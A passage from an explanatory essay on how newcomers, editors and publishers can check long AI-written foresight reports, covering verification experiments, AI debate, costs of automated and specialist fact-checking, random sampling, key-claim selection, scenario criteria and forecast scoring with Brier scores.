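Part of the problem was that people left out symptoms. Their first message was incomplete in 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations or more, and people often didn't include it in their answers. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

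The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all well behind current ones. A better model would presumably ask for the missing symptoms and make fewer wrong suggestions, but it wouldn't make the user any better at spotting the wrong ones that remain. The same problem could arise if a newcomer asks an agent for five forecasts about kelp prices and keeps the two that sound most plausible.

### Help from a second AI

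A newcomer can also ask another AI to check the report, but the kind of help matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 short answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw three passages picked out by a search program, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

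The paper gives each group's overall accuracy $C$ and the share of answers it accepted, $A$. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that a group caught must be about

$$\frac{0.3 - (A - C)}{0.6}.$$

The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| Help | Seconds per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
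| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 41% | 98% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people with the AI explanation failed to spot more than half of the wrong answers. They also worked fastest and were just as confident as the others. The explanation did the most harm on answers that summarised several parts of an article, which are the closest thing in the experiment to a foresight report's conclusions.

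The experiment's design put the explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected anyway. An AI instructed to assess the answer impartially would do better, and the specialists in DeepFact did improve when software gave them reasons and evidence. But a newcomer can easily prompt a chatbot for the same one-sided justification by asking "Why is this claim right?" It is safer to ask for the passages that bear on the claim and then read them.

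Another remedy is to have one AI defend the claim and another argue against it before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a story and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer about the story 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help, though they still chose the wrong answer after about one debate in eight.

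Debate helped there partly because the debaters could quote the story and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weaker AI models as judges. On tasks where the debaters had no text that the judge lacked, debate was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone.

In a debate about a foresight report, a new reader would be able to judge some disputes but not others. If the debaters disagree about whether a page supports a claim, they can quote the page and the reader can check it. But neither side can quote a passage that settles whether kelp prices will fall by 2040, so the reader may side with the better writer. This is a real risk, since in one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political topics when it had personal information about its audience. Both debaters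 might also miss the same study.

### From eight questions to 300 pages

Most of these experiments differ greatly from reading a 300-page report. Theta's explanations were at most 180 words long, and the task with the animal articles took 17 minutes on average. If most people miss a contradiction between two sentences in one paragraph, they will probably do worse when the sentences are 70 pages apart. Readers of long reports also jump around. Users of Asta skipped the introduction 43% of the time, so they could easily miss a caveat that appears only there.

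The experiments also had unusually many errors, with between 30% and 50% of the AI's answers wrong. When errors are rarer, someone who has read 50 correct claims in a row may stop looking. On the other hand, participants earned a few dollars whatever they decided, while someone about to invest in a kelp farm has a strong reason to spend a whole day checking. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which aids help than about what share of errors a determined newcomer would find.

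### What a newcomer can and cannot check

A newcomer can answer the simpler audit questions, such as whether a source exists, and can check arithmetic and look for contradictions. The examples below come from the imaginary seaweed report.

| What to check | How | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the source exists | Search for the exact title and author | A survey of kelp growers that nobody carried out |
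| Arithmetic | Redo the sum and compare the units | A rise from 40,000 to 60,000 tonnes described as 150% growth |
| Contradictions | Search the report for every mention of an important number | 300 farms on page 12 and 500 on page 80 |
| Dates | Find when someone collected the data, as well as when they published it | A "current" price from 2019 |
| Passage against claim | Read the passage and the text around it | A result from two test sites presented as a national trend |

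The last check is the hardest, because a technical passage may use words the newcomer doesn't understand. An AI can define them, but the reader should compare the passage with the claim before asking the AI for its verdict.

Omissions, such as a disease that has destroyed kelp farms elsewhere, are much harder to find. Lee and colleagues point out that users get no warning when the system fails to retrieve information they don't already know. A newcomer can ask a separate agent what usually makes seaweed farms fail, without showing it the report, and then compare its answer with the report. This may reveal the missing disease, but the report could still have gaps even if the comparison finds none.

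Newcomers also struggle to weigh evidence. Suppose one trial found that kelp farming was profitable and three found that it wasn't. A newcomer who just counts the trials will get the wrong answer if the three used a method that growers have since abandoned. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, where documents had no source names, some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of credibility.

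A newcomer will also have trouble judging a source's standing. They can find out who paid for a study, whether the journal has retracted it and what else its author has written, but they can't learn from those facts what people in the field think of the study.

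## How much of a 300-page report must be checked, and at what cost

Even the checks a newcomer can do take time, and a long report contains far more claims than anyone will want to look up. Suppose an AI agent writes a 300-page report on flooding in Sandmouth, an imaginary coastal city, with an average of 20 checkable claims per page, or 6,000 in total. A page of statistics will have more claims than a page of scenario, but most of the costs below rise and fall with the total number.

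### Checking everything

Huang and colleagues reported that their verifier, DeepFact-Eval, cost $1.16 a claim to run. At that rate, checking the Sandmouth report would cost about $7,000. Checking related claims in groups of ten cost $0.21 a claim, or about $1,300 for the report, but was less accurate.

Specialists cost far more. The team's benchmark of 944 claims took specialists over 400 hours in total, or about 25 minutes a claim, including several rounds of rechecking. At that pace, 6,000 claims would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The specialists earned about $30 an hour on average, so the bill would be roughly $76,000. This estimate may be too high, because the team chose important and doubtful claims, which probably take longer to check than most. But the specialists were PhD students, and a consultant would charge much more. The quality of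 the checking would probably suffer too, because the team noticed in a pilot that people's attention faded over long sessions.

The software prices are already dated, because Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's December 2025 rates for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. Most of the $1.16 paid for reading, because DeepFact-Eval read more than 500,000 tokens for each claim.

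Judging a claim costs very little once the evidence has been found. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) puts the price of checking one fact at about a third of a cent. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave 27,751 verdicts on medical claims for $149.82, or about half a cent each. But a separate program had already found the evidence, and finding evidence is most of the work.

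| Method | Cost per claim | 6,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing claims with the cited sources only (DEER) | $0.001 | $6 |
| GPT-5.4, with the evidence already found | $0.005 | $32 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | $0.21 | $1,260 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | $1.16 | $6,960 |
| Specialists at $30 an hour | $12.71 | $76,000 |

Verifiers may also learn to search less. *EAVer* (2026) describes a small model, trained to check long answers, that makes about three searches per text. The earlier system with the fewest searches made almost 16 and was less accurate. So the $7,000 cost will probably fall a good deal, though not to $32.

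Paying for more searching doesn't always improve accuracy. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-Researcher search more deeply, its cost rose from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.3%.

### What the software leaves behind

A reader who spends $7,000 checking a 300-page report with DeepFact-Eval will still have hundreds of unsupported claims in it. That number follows from the tool's published results, in which it judged 83.4% of claims correctly and approved 88.2% of the supported ones, and 85.7% of the claims it approved were supported.

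Let $s$ be the share of test claims that were supported. The verifier correctly approved $0.882s$ and wrongly rejected $0.118s$. Its wrong approvals must have been

$$0.882s \times \frac{0.143}{0.857} \approx 0.147s.$$

All its mistakes together came to 16.6% of the claims, so

$$0.118s + 0.147s = 0.166, \quad \text{which gives } s \approx 0.63.$$

About 37% of the test claims were therefore unsupported. The verifier mistakenly approved a quarter of these, or about 9% of all claims.

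Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the benchmark's claims were unsupported. At that rate, the Sandmouth report would have 1,620 unsupported claims and 4,380 supported ones. DeepFact-Eval would approve about 400 of the unsupported claims and flag about 520 of the supported ones. About 9% of the claims it approved would be unsupported, compared with 27% of all claims in the report.

The trade-off is different for other verifiers. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares several on scientific claims, including AttrScore-3B, a small model that rarely rejects a good citation, and GPT-4o, which rejects more than half of the good ones. The table applies their results to the Sandmouth report. Because the tests were different, the table shows the size of the trade-off but not which verifier is best.

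| Verifier | Unsupported claims approved (of 1,620) | Supported claims flagged (of 4,380) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 400 | 520 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 710 | 480 |
| AttrScore-3B | 750 | 440 |
| GPT-4o | 130 | 2,370 |

GPT-4o's strictness would suit a short list of claims that a lot of money depends on. On a whole report, it would produce thousands of false alarms. With DeepFact-Eval, checking claims one at a time instead of in groups of ten costs $5,700 more and catches about 310 more unsupported claims, or about $18 for each additional one.

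The 27% is probably too high for a whole report. Haque and colleagues estimate that the citations in AI-written financial reports fail to verify 10% to 20% of the claims. At 10%, DeepFact-Eval would catch about 450 of the Sandmouth report's 600 unsupported claims but also flag about 640 supported ones. As reports improve, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms, and people who see mostly false alarms may stop taking the flags seriously.

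### What a random sample can show

Instead of checking everything, an editor could check 300 of the 6,000 claims, chosen at random. Suppose all 300 are right. If a share $p$ of the report's claims were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be about

$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

If 1% of the report's claims were wrong, the chance of checking 300 and finding no errors would be just under 5%. An editor who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after $n$ checks without an error is roughly $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed that their operations had no complications. In the Sandmouth report, an error rate of 1% would still mean 60 errors.

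One error among the 300 changes the range more than one might expect. By the formula in *First time seeing a rare event*, the report would then probably have between 2 and 94 errors. If 15 of the 300 claims are wrong, the estimated rate is 5%, and the 95% range is

$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{300}},$$

or roughly 2.5% to 7.5%. That means between 150 and 450 errors in the whole report.

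All of this assumes that the checker recognises every error they see. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US regulator PCAOB, warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a misstatement. If the checker notices only three quarters of the errors, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with about 80 errors instead of 60.

The editor should also pick claims one by one from across the report. Reading 15 whole pages would cover 300 claims too, but errors tend to cluster. One misread table could cause many errors on one page and none on the next 20, so a sample of 15 pages might make the report look much more or less accurate than it is.

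Checking a sample of the report's claims can't show what the report omits. Auditors have the same problem with unrecorded debts, which they can't find by sampling the recorded ones. The PCAOB suggests looking at later payments instead, where an unrecorded purchase will show up. Similarly, the editor could pick ten studies of Sandmouth's coast from a recent review of flood research and see whether the report mentions them.

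*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) recommends checking a 25% stratified sample, which takes some items from every group, such as each chapter. This rule applies to tools that extract facts from a paper they are given. Gogovi tells students to check every reference that a chatbot produces from memory. A research agent that writes from condensed notes doesn't fit either case well.

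The precision of a check depends mainly on how many claims are checked, so a percentage is also the wrong way to set the sample size. For a memo with 40 claims, 25% is ten, and if all ten are right, as many as nine of the 40 could still be wrong. For the Sandmouth report, 25% is 1,500 claims, and if all of those are right, no more than about ten of the 6,000 are likely to be wrong. The memo's reader therefore needs to check a higher percentage, while the long report's reader could check a much lower one.

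A small random sample can quickly expose a bad report. If 27% of the claims are unsupported, 30 checks should turn up about eight of them. But a sample is likely to miss any particular error. Checking 300 of the report's 6,000 claims gives only a 5% chance of including a given claim, and the editor would have to check 5,700 to raise that chance to 95%. Sampling can therefore estimate how reliable the report is overall, but it can't verify the particular number on which the city's decision depends.

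Nor does a good grade make the recommendations safe. If a recommendation needs six claims to be true, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all six will be right only

$$0.95^6 \approx 74\%$$

of the time. About one recommendation in four would rest on an error.

### Choosing the key claims

Financial auditors treat large items separately. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), from the GAO and a council of federal inspectors general (CIGIE), gives the example of examining every inventory item worth more than $10 million and sampling the rest. For suitable accounts, it also recommends monetary unit sampling, in which every dollar has the same chance of selection, so an auditor is about 100 times as likely to pick a $10,000 invoice as a $100 one.

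Claims don't come with dollar amounts, so the checker needs another way to find the large ones. The surest is to start from a conclusion and work back. Suppose the Sandmouth report recommends building a €900 million tidal barrier by 2040. Its reason is that a severe storm, of the kind that comes once in 100 years, would pour over the sea wall by 2060. This depends on three numbers. Such a storm now raises the sea to 2.9 metres, the sea will rise by another 0.4 metres, and the wall is 3.1 metres high:

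$$2.9 + 0.4 = 3.3 > 3.1.$$

The checker then changes each number by a plausible amount to see whether the conclusion still holds. If the sea rises by only 0.3 metres, the water still reaches 3.2 metres and comes over the wall. If the wall is actually 3.5 metres high, it keeps the water out, and the report contains no reason to build the barrier. The wall's height is therefore a key claim, although it may appear only once, in a description of the harbour.

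Some claims are also more likely to be wrong than others. The checker can rank claims by multiplying each one's importance by a rough guess at its chance of being wrong. Huang and colleagues rate importance from 1, for an irrelevant claim, to 5, for a claim without which the main argument collapses. The guesses below are invented, and only the resulting order matters.

| Claim | Importance | Chance of error | Product |
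|---|---|---|---|
| A severe storm now raises the sea to 2.9 metres (drawn from four studies) | 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| The sea will rise by 0.4 metres by 2060 (from one scenario in a climate report) | 4 | 20% | 0.8 |
| The wall is 3.1 metres high (from the city's own survey) | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| The last serious flood was in 1978 | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |

The ranking is most useful for deciding what to check first. The checker should look up every claim that scores 5 for importance, even if it is probably right. Finding the height of a wall, for example, may take only five minutes. The checker can reasonably assume a high chance of error for numbers, conclusions drawn from several sources, and anything a verifier has flagged.

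Huang and colleagues chose claims for their specialists to check by both importance and risk. In their example, 75% of the selected claims came from the top two levels of importance and none from the lowest. Within each level, claims that software had marked as doubtful were more likely to be selected. Their scale measures importance to the report's argument, so a reader with a different decision in mind has to score the claims again.

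The claim about the wall is also ambiguous. The 3.1 metres could be its height above average sea level or above the street, and perhaps only one of these is true. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research, splits an ambiguous claim into its separate readings and checks both.

If the report makes ten recommendations and each depends on six claims, there are 60 key claims, or 1% of the total. DeepFact-Eval could check them for about $70. Specialists working at the benchmark's pace would need about 25 hours.

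The result for the key claims can't be used to estimate the accuracy of the other 5,940. GAO/CIGIE likewise forbid auditors from projecting results for items they picked by hand to the rest of the account. A publisher that has checked only the key claims shouldn't advertise that "98% of the facts we checked were right", because it needs a random sample to support that claim.

### An afternoon, a week or a full audit

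The plans below combine these methods. They assume about three minutes to open a source and compare a passage with an ordinary claim, and 17 to 20 minutes to research a key claim properly.

| Budget | Key claims | Other claims | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| An afternoon (4 hours) | The six behind one recommendation | 30 at random | The reader can use that recommendation with some confidence |
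| A week (40 hours and about $70) | All 60 | 300 at random | The main advice has a sound factual basis, and the error rate is probably low |
| A full audit (about 370 hours and $7,000) | All 60 | All by software, then people check the flagged ones and 300 of the approved ones | The publisher can correct most errors and estimate how many remain |

A reader with an afternoon should start with the recommendation they might act on and spend half an hour tracing it back to its six key claims. Checking those takes about two hours, which leaves an hour and a half for 30 randomly chosen claims. If eight of the 30 are unsupported, the report is about as bad as the ones in the benchmark, and asking for a new one makes more sense than repairing it. If all 30 are fine, up to about 10% of the report's claims could still be wrong, so the reader should check any other part before quoting it.

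In a week, one person can trace all ten recommendations (about five hours), research the 60 key claims (17 hours) and check 300 random claims (15 hours), with three hours left for corrections. The $70 pays for DeepFact-Eval to check the key claims as well, preferably after the person has reached a verdict. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* advises sending a claim to a person when tools give conflicting or inconclusive results. If the checker is new to the subject, those are the claims to show a specialist.

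For the full audit, software checks all 6,000 claims first and, at the 27% rate, flags about 1,740. Judging a flag is quicker than checking a claim from scratch. In Huang and colleagues' study, a specialist took roughly 17 minutes to check a claim for the first time and roughly nine to judge a disputed verdict from the first verifier, assuming the same average pace for all the claims. At that pace, the flags would take about 270 hours, the key claims another 17, and a random sample of 300 claims that the software approved about 85. The total is about 370 hours, or $11,000 at $30 an hour, plus $7,000 for software.

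Skipping a few flags does limited harm if there isn't time to check them all. Huang and colleagues replayed their experiment as if the specialists had judged only some of the disputes. After three rounds, accuracy on the known-answer claims was 90.9% with all disputes judged and 89.5% with three quarters judged, but only 76.2% with one quarter judged.

Publishers will be most tempted to skip the random sample of approved claims, because the software has already passed them. At the 27% rate, checking the sample would find about 28 unsupported claims, and the publisher could estimate from them that the software had wrongly approved about 400 in total. The publisher could then run a second verifier or tell readers how many errors to expect. Without the sample, the publisher would probably believe that the report had no unsupported claims left.

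### When a shorter report is better

An AI agent can write a report for far less than it costs to check one. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), the agents' average cost per report ranged from about one cent to $2.13. Checking 100 claims with DeepFact-Eval costs $116. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that deliberately false news articles cost between 3 and 169 times as much to verify with an AI agent as to generate.

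Extra length also makes errors harder to find if the amount of checking stays the same. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) examines this with sets of 10 to 80 claims of known accuracy. A checker picks a few claims at random and passes the set if all of them are supported. If one claim is false and the checker picks ten, the checker will miss the error half the time in a set of 20 and seven times out of eight in a set of 80. Adding true but unimportant claims therefore makes a false one less likely to be found.

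If nobody will pay for more than a week of checking, a 30-page report on the barrier alone would serve the city better than a 300-page report on flooding in general. With the same number of claims per page, the shorter report would have 600 claims. DeepFact-Eval could check them all for about $700, and judging the claims it flags would take about 27 hours, which leaves time in the week for the key claims.

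The city should ask the agent to write the short report from scratch, starting from the decision, and to give each key claim with its source and the supporting passage. The agent shouldn't summarize the long report, because a summary can drop qualifications and would still rest on thousands of unchecked claims. If some officials want the wider background, the agent can put it in a separate document marked "unchecked" on every page.

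## Whether a foresight report should be judged by accuracy, and how its forecasts can be scored

A checker who confirmed all 60 key claims in the Sandmouth report would know that its advice had a sound factual basis, but not how good its account of 2060 was. Many foresight practitioners think accuracy is the wrong test for that part, because a scenario isn't a prediction. Forecasters reply that unless statements about the future can be scored, nobody can learn whether to trust the person or agent who made them.

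### What practitioners ask of a scenario

Practitioners' favourite example is the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s its planners wrote several scenarios, ranging from oil producers restricting supply to growth continuing without a crisis. When the 1973 oil embargo came, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption of that kind. Practitioners would say it doesn't matter that most of the scenarios didn't come true.

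Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, collect the criteria that planners use instead of accuracy:

- A scenario is plausible if it could happen, even if it is unlikely.
- It is internally consistent if its parts don't contradict one another.
- It is relevant if it bears on a decision that the reader has to make.
- It is challenging if it questions what the organisation expects.
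- A set of scenarios is differentiated if they differ in structure and aren't just variations on one base case.

Planners treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible and don't rank them by likelihood.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. They think governments should prepare for such AI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. AI models drafted most of the RAND report, while people directed, fact-checked and revised it.

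Usefulness is hard to measure, which weakens the practitioners' case. A manager who finds a set of scenarios eye-opening may not make better decisions afterwards. Scenario planning is supposed to counter biases such as tunnel vision, but Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed. Shell is also only one company, and people tell its story because the exercise worked.

### Software that searches for different futures

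A planning workshop usually produces three to five scenarios, often by combining just two uncertain factors. Polyscene, a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, searches more widely. An analyst describes the present situation, the events that could change it, and any rules that must always hold. The program searches for every distinct outcome that a limited number of events can produce, and writes one scenario for each.

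Their simplified version of Shell's exercise starts in 1972, with the oil cartel OPEC united and the Middle East at peace. A war can break out, the United States can resupply Israel, the cartel can impose an embargo or split, and the economy can grow. One rule is that an embargo can't stay in force after the cartel splits. The program rejects any story that breaks this rule, so it checks for internal consistency automatically.

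In a larger test, the program started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, so there are $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible combinations. With a limit of five events, the program produced eight outcomes, and across them five of the pairs went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, and all three were among those five pairs. Someone who picked five pairs at random would have included all three about 2% of the time, but anyone who followed the news would also have done better than chance.

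The size of the set matters when judging this result. A set of all 32,768 combinations couldn't have missed anything, but it would not have helped a planner. Anyone who credits a report because one of its scenarios came true should therefore also ask how many scenarios it contained and how different they were.

### Hallucinations as creative material

Draeger and Bevolo, a foresight director and a futures researcher, argue that even an AI system's inventions can be valuable in foresight, because the field deals with things that don't exist yet. They propose a process with four steps:

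1. Practitioners give the AI extensive sources on a subject and prompt it for output.
2. They examine the output critically and separate the hallucinations from the rest.
3. They imagine what would follow if each hallucination were true, now or in the future.
4. They use the best ideas to finish the work or to write a new prompt.

Suppose an AI agent is writing about the future of buses in Kestrel, an imaginary city. It states that a neighbouring city already uses driverless buses to deliver parcels at night. This is false, but a planner who wonders whether Kestrel's buses could do the same might have found a good way to pay for them.

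The second step is essential because a planner who doesn't know that the parcel service is invented may budget for it as a proven source of income. Draeger and Bevolo's argument is therefore a reason to check facts carefully, and it offers little to a newcomer who can't tell which statements are false. It is also safer to ask the agent for ten strange ideas and have it label them as invented. Draeger and Bevolo call their process a starting point for further testing, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better foresight.

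### Scenarios that start from a false present

Scenarios judged by their usefulness still need accurate facts, because a scenario is plausible only if events could lead to it from the real present. In the small model of Shell's exercise, if the analyst wrongly records that the oil cartel has already split, the program can no longer produce the embargo scenario. Only a united cartel can keep an embargo in force, and nothing in the model can reunite it. The remaining scenarios could still be consistent, relevant and different from one another, but a planner who used them would be unprepared for the 1973 embargo.

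A workshop can make the same mistake less visibly. If everyone in Kestrel believes that a driverless bus trial ran for two years without human help, they may write excellent scenarios about how fast the buses will spread. But if an attendant had to take over twice a day, the team has left out a future in which the buses never work well enough, even though the discussion might feel very useful.

So the facts behind a scenario need checking too, as in the audit of *AI 2027*.

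### Turning a scenario into a question

Forecasters want to go further and score what a report says about the future as well. To do this, they turn its statements into questions with a date and rules for deciding the answer. Take this sentence from the Kestrel report:

> By the early 2030s, driverless buses are a familiar sight in Kestrel.

In 2032, two people who saw a driverless bus every week could still disagree about whether this forecast had come true, because each bus had an attendant. The table shows a version that they could settle without arguing.

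| Part of the question | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will buses with no driver or attendant on board carry at least 10% of Kestrel's bus passengers in 2031? |
| Source | The city transport authority's annual report for 2031 |
| Deadline for the answer | 31 December 2032 |
| What counts | Only journeys by paying passengers; a remote operator may supervise the bus |
| If nobody publishes the figure | The question is void |

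The date in a forecast can shift by decades depending on how the event is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Readers would get a very different picture depending on which date a report quoted as the arrival of "human-level AI".

The rewritten question still needs a probability. If the original sentence came from a scenario, the author can instead give the answer expected in each scenario, such as over 10% in one and under 1% in another. The actual figure for 2031 would then help show which scenario was unfolding.

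### The Brier score

Once people know the answers, they can calculate a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the Kestrel report made three forecasts for the end of 2027:

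| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city licenses driverless buses | 90% | Happened | $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ |
| The drivers' union goes on strike | 20% | Didn't happen | $(0.2-0)^2 = 0.04$ |
| A single fare costs more than €3 | 70% | Didn't happen | $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ |

The Brier score is $(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49)/3 = 0.18$. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Most of this score comes from the forecast about fares, because squaring the gaps gives confident mistakes more weight. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

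However, a score of 0.18 from three forecasts is weak evidence of the report's quality. If fares really had a 70% chance of passing €3, the forecast was exactly right and the outcome was bad luck. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 70% for each of 50 such events and another says 60%. The second forecaster will still get the better score about 22% of the time. Few reports contain even 50 forecasts, so a single report's score usually can't show whether its author has much skill.

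Scores are also comparable only when agents answer the same questions. Otherwise, an agent can improve its average by adding easy forecasts, such as a 1% chance that Kestrel will abolish all its buses next year.

Some publishers score their forecasts without using probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. It would be 67% if those all counted as hits, so the result depends heavily on the grading, which the publisher does itself. But the publisher leaves the original wording unchanged and gives a reason for each grade, so readers can judge the grades for themselves.

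Many of the missed predictions got the direction right but the timing wrong. In 2018, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. By 2022, chips were at the centre of American export controls. The prediction still counts as a miss, although a company that had acted on it might have been glad it did. Without probabilities, readers also can't tell whether the publisher was almost certain of each event or just thought it more likely than not.

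### Software that writes the questions and finds the answers

Writing good questions takes a lot of work, but software can now do much of it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read 2,500 news articles and company forecasts and propose questions about the last months of 2025. Other agents added precise rules. Separate agents then rejected questions that were ambiguous, poor tests of forecasting skill or hard to settle online. Of 14,073 questions, 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

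In January 2026, three copies of an agent looked up the answers, and a fourth agent on a different model stepped in when they disagreed. As a check, an expert forecaster settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. Three of the 100 had no valid answer, and the agents got four wrong. The team therefore estimates that about 96% of its questions were usable and that the agents settled about 95% correctly. With only 100 checks, their error rate could be from about 2% to 10%.

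Some usable questions aren't worth asking. When outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions, they accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Bosse and colleagues work for FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, but the test is sensibly designed and the newer models did better on it, as expected. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. About 29% of the events happened, so forecasting 29% every time would have scored about 0.21.

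The models' probabilities were also too high overall, averaging between 37% and 42%, and a foresight report is worth checking for the same bias. Plans announced by large institutions almost never happened within three months, so a report that lists government announcements as if they were already on schedule is probably too optimistic.

### Good evidence and the wrong forecast

An AI agent can use relevant evidence and still forecast badly. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 500 tasks about the near future of AI research. The agents had to predict which research direction would gain momentum, identify which problem was holding a field back, rank research plans, or choose where to publish a project. They could search only papers from before a cut-off date. The team compared the agents' answers with targets based on later papers.

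The table shows results for GPT-5.2 alone and for three research agents built on it. All scores run from 0 to 1. A program trained on people's ratings estimated how persuasive the answers were.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | Three research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Match with later developments | 0.619 | 0.636–0.648 |
| Support from earlier papers | Not applicable | 0.642–0.653 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.688 | 0.741–0.748 |

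Consulting the papers made the answers more persuasive but only slightly better at matching what happened next. In one case, an agent built on another model scored 0.892 for its evidence but 0.200 for its match with the future. It ranked work on testing AI in physical or simulated bodies last because the tools were immature, but in the target that gap was the most urgent problem to solve.

Tian and colleagues found that agents often confused causes with symptoms, picked the wrong level of detail, recommended the wrong kind of action, or misjudged how soon something would matter. Making the agents check for these mistakes before answering raised their score for matching later developments by only 0.028 on average.

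The targets show what researchers later published, which may not be what they should have worked on. Even so, the results are a reason not to trust a foresight report's forecasts just because its citations are correct. A reader can use a register to confirm that a paper describes the tools as immature, but still has to ask why immaturity makes the work less important.

### AI and expert forecasters

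Evidence now shows that AI can forecast. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested business judgment on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. AI models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training read the same 500-word summaries and predicted which projects would raise the most. Each model compared every project with every other in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and the managers together covered the same 870. The researchers filed all the predictions publicly before anyone knew the results.

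The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 79% of the pairs in the right order. The best investor got 67% right and the managers' combined ranking got 56%, while guessing would give 50%. With only 30 projects, the model's lead over the best investor could be luck ($p = 0.063$), but its lead over the managers almost certainly isn't.

Who looked good depended on the measure. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's top five raised 50%. The managers were poor at ranking mediocre projects but good at spotting the few big successes, which is what matters to someone choosing investments. Csaszar and colleagues' method would also suit a foresight report that ranks, say, 20 technologies by promise.

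The best AI systems now forecast general questions about world events about as well as the best people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest on a popular forecasting site, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that in another Metaculus contest that summer, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question. That gap could easily be due to chance, and it was down from about 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

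Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises several objections to the first of these comparisons. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have since answered different ones, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for difficulty. All the questions are yes-or-no, and some AI systems that saw prediction-market prices copied them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and it was writing in the spring, when human forecasters still led. But the institute also warns that its human scores are getting old, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

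The winning systems are mostly purpose-built forecasters that research each question at length. An agent that writes a 300-page report with occasional probabilities may not research each one as carefully, so its forecasts may not be as good.

### Statements that nobody can score yet

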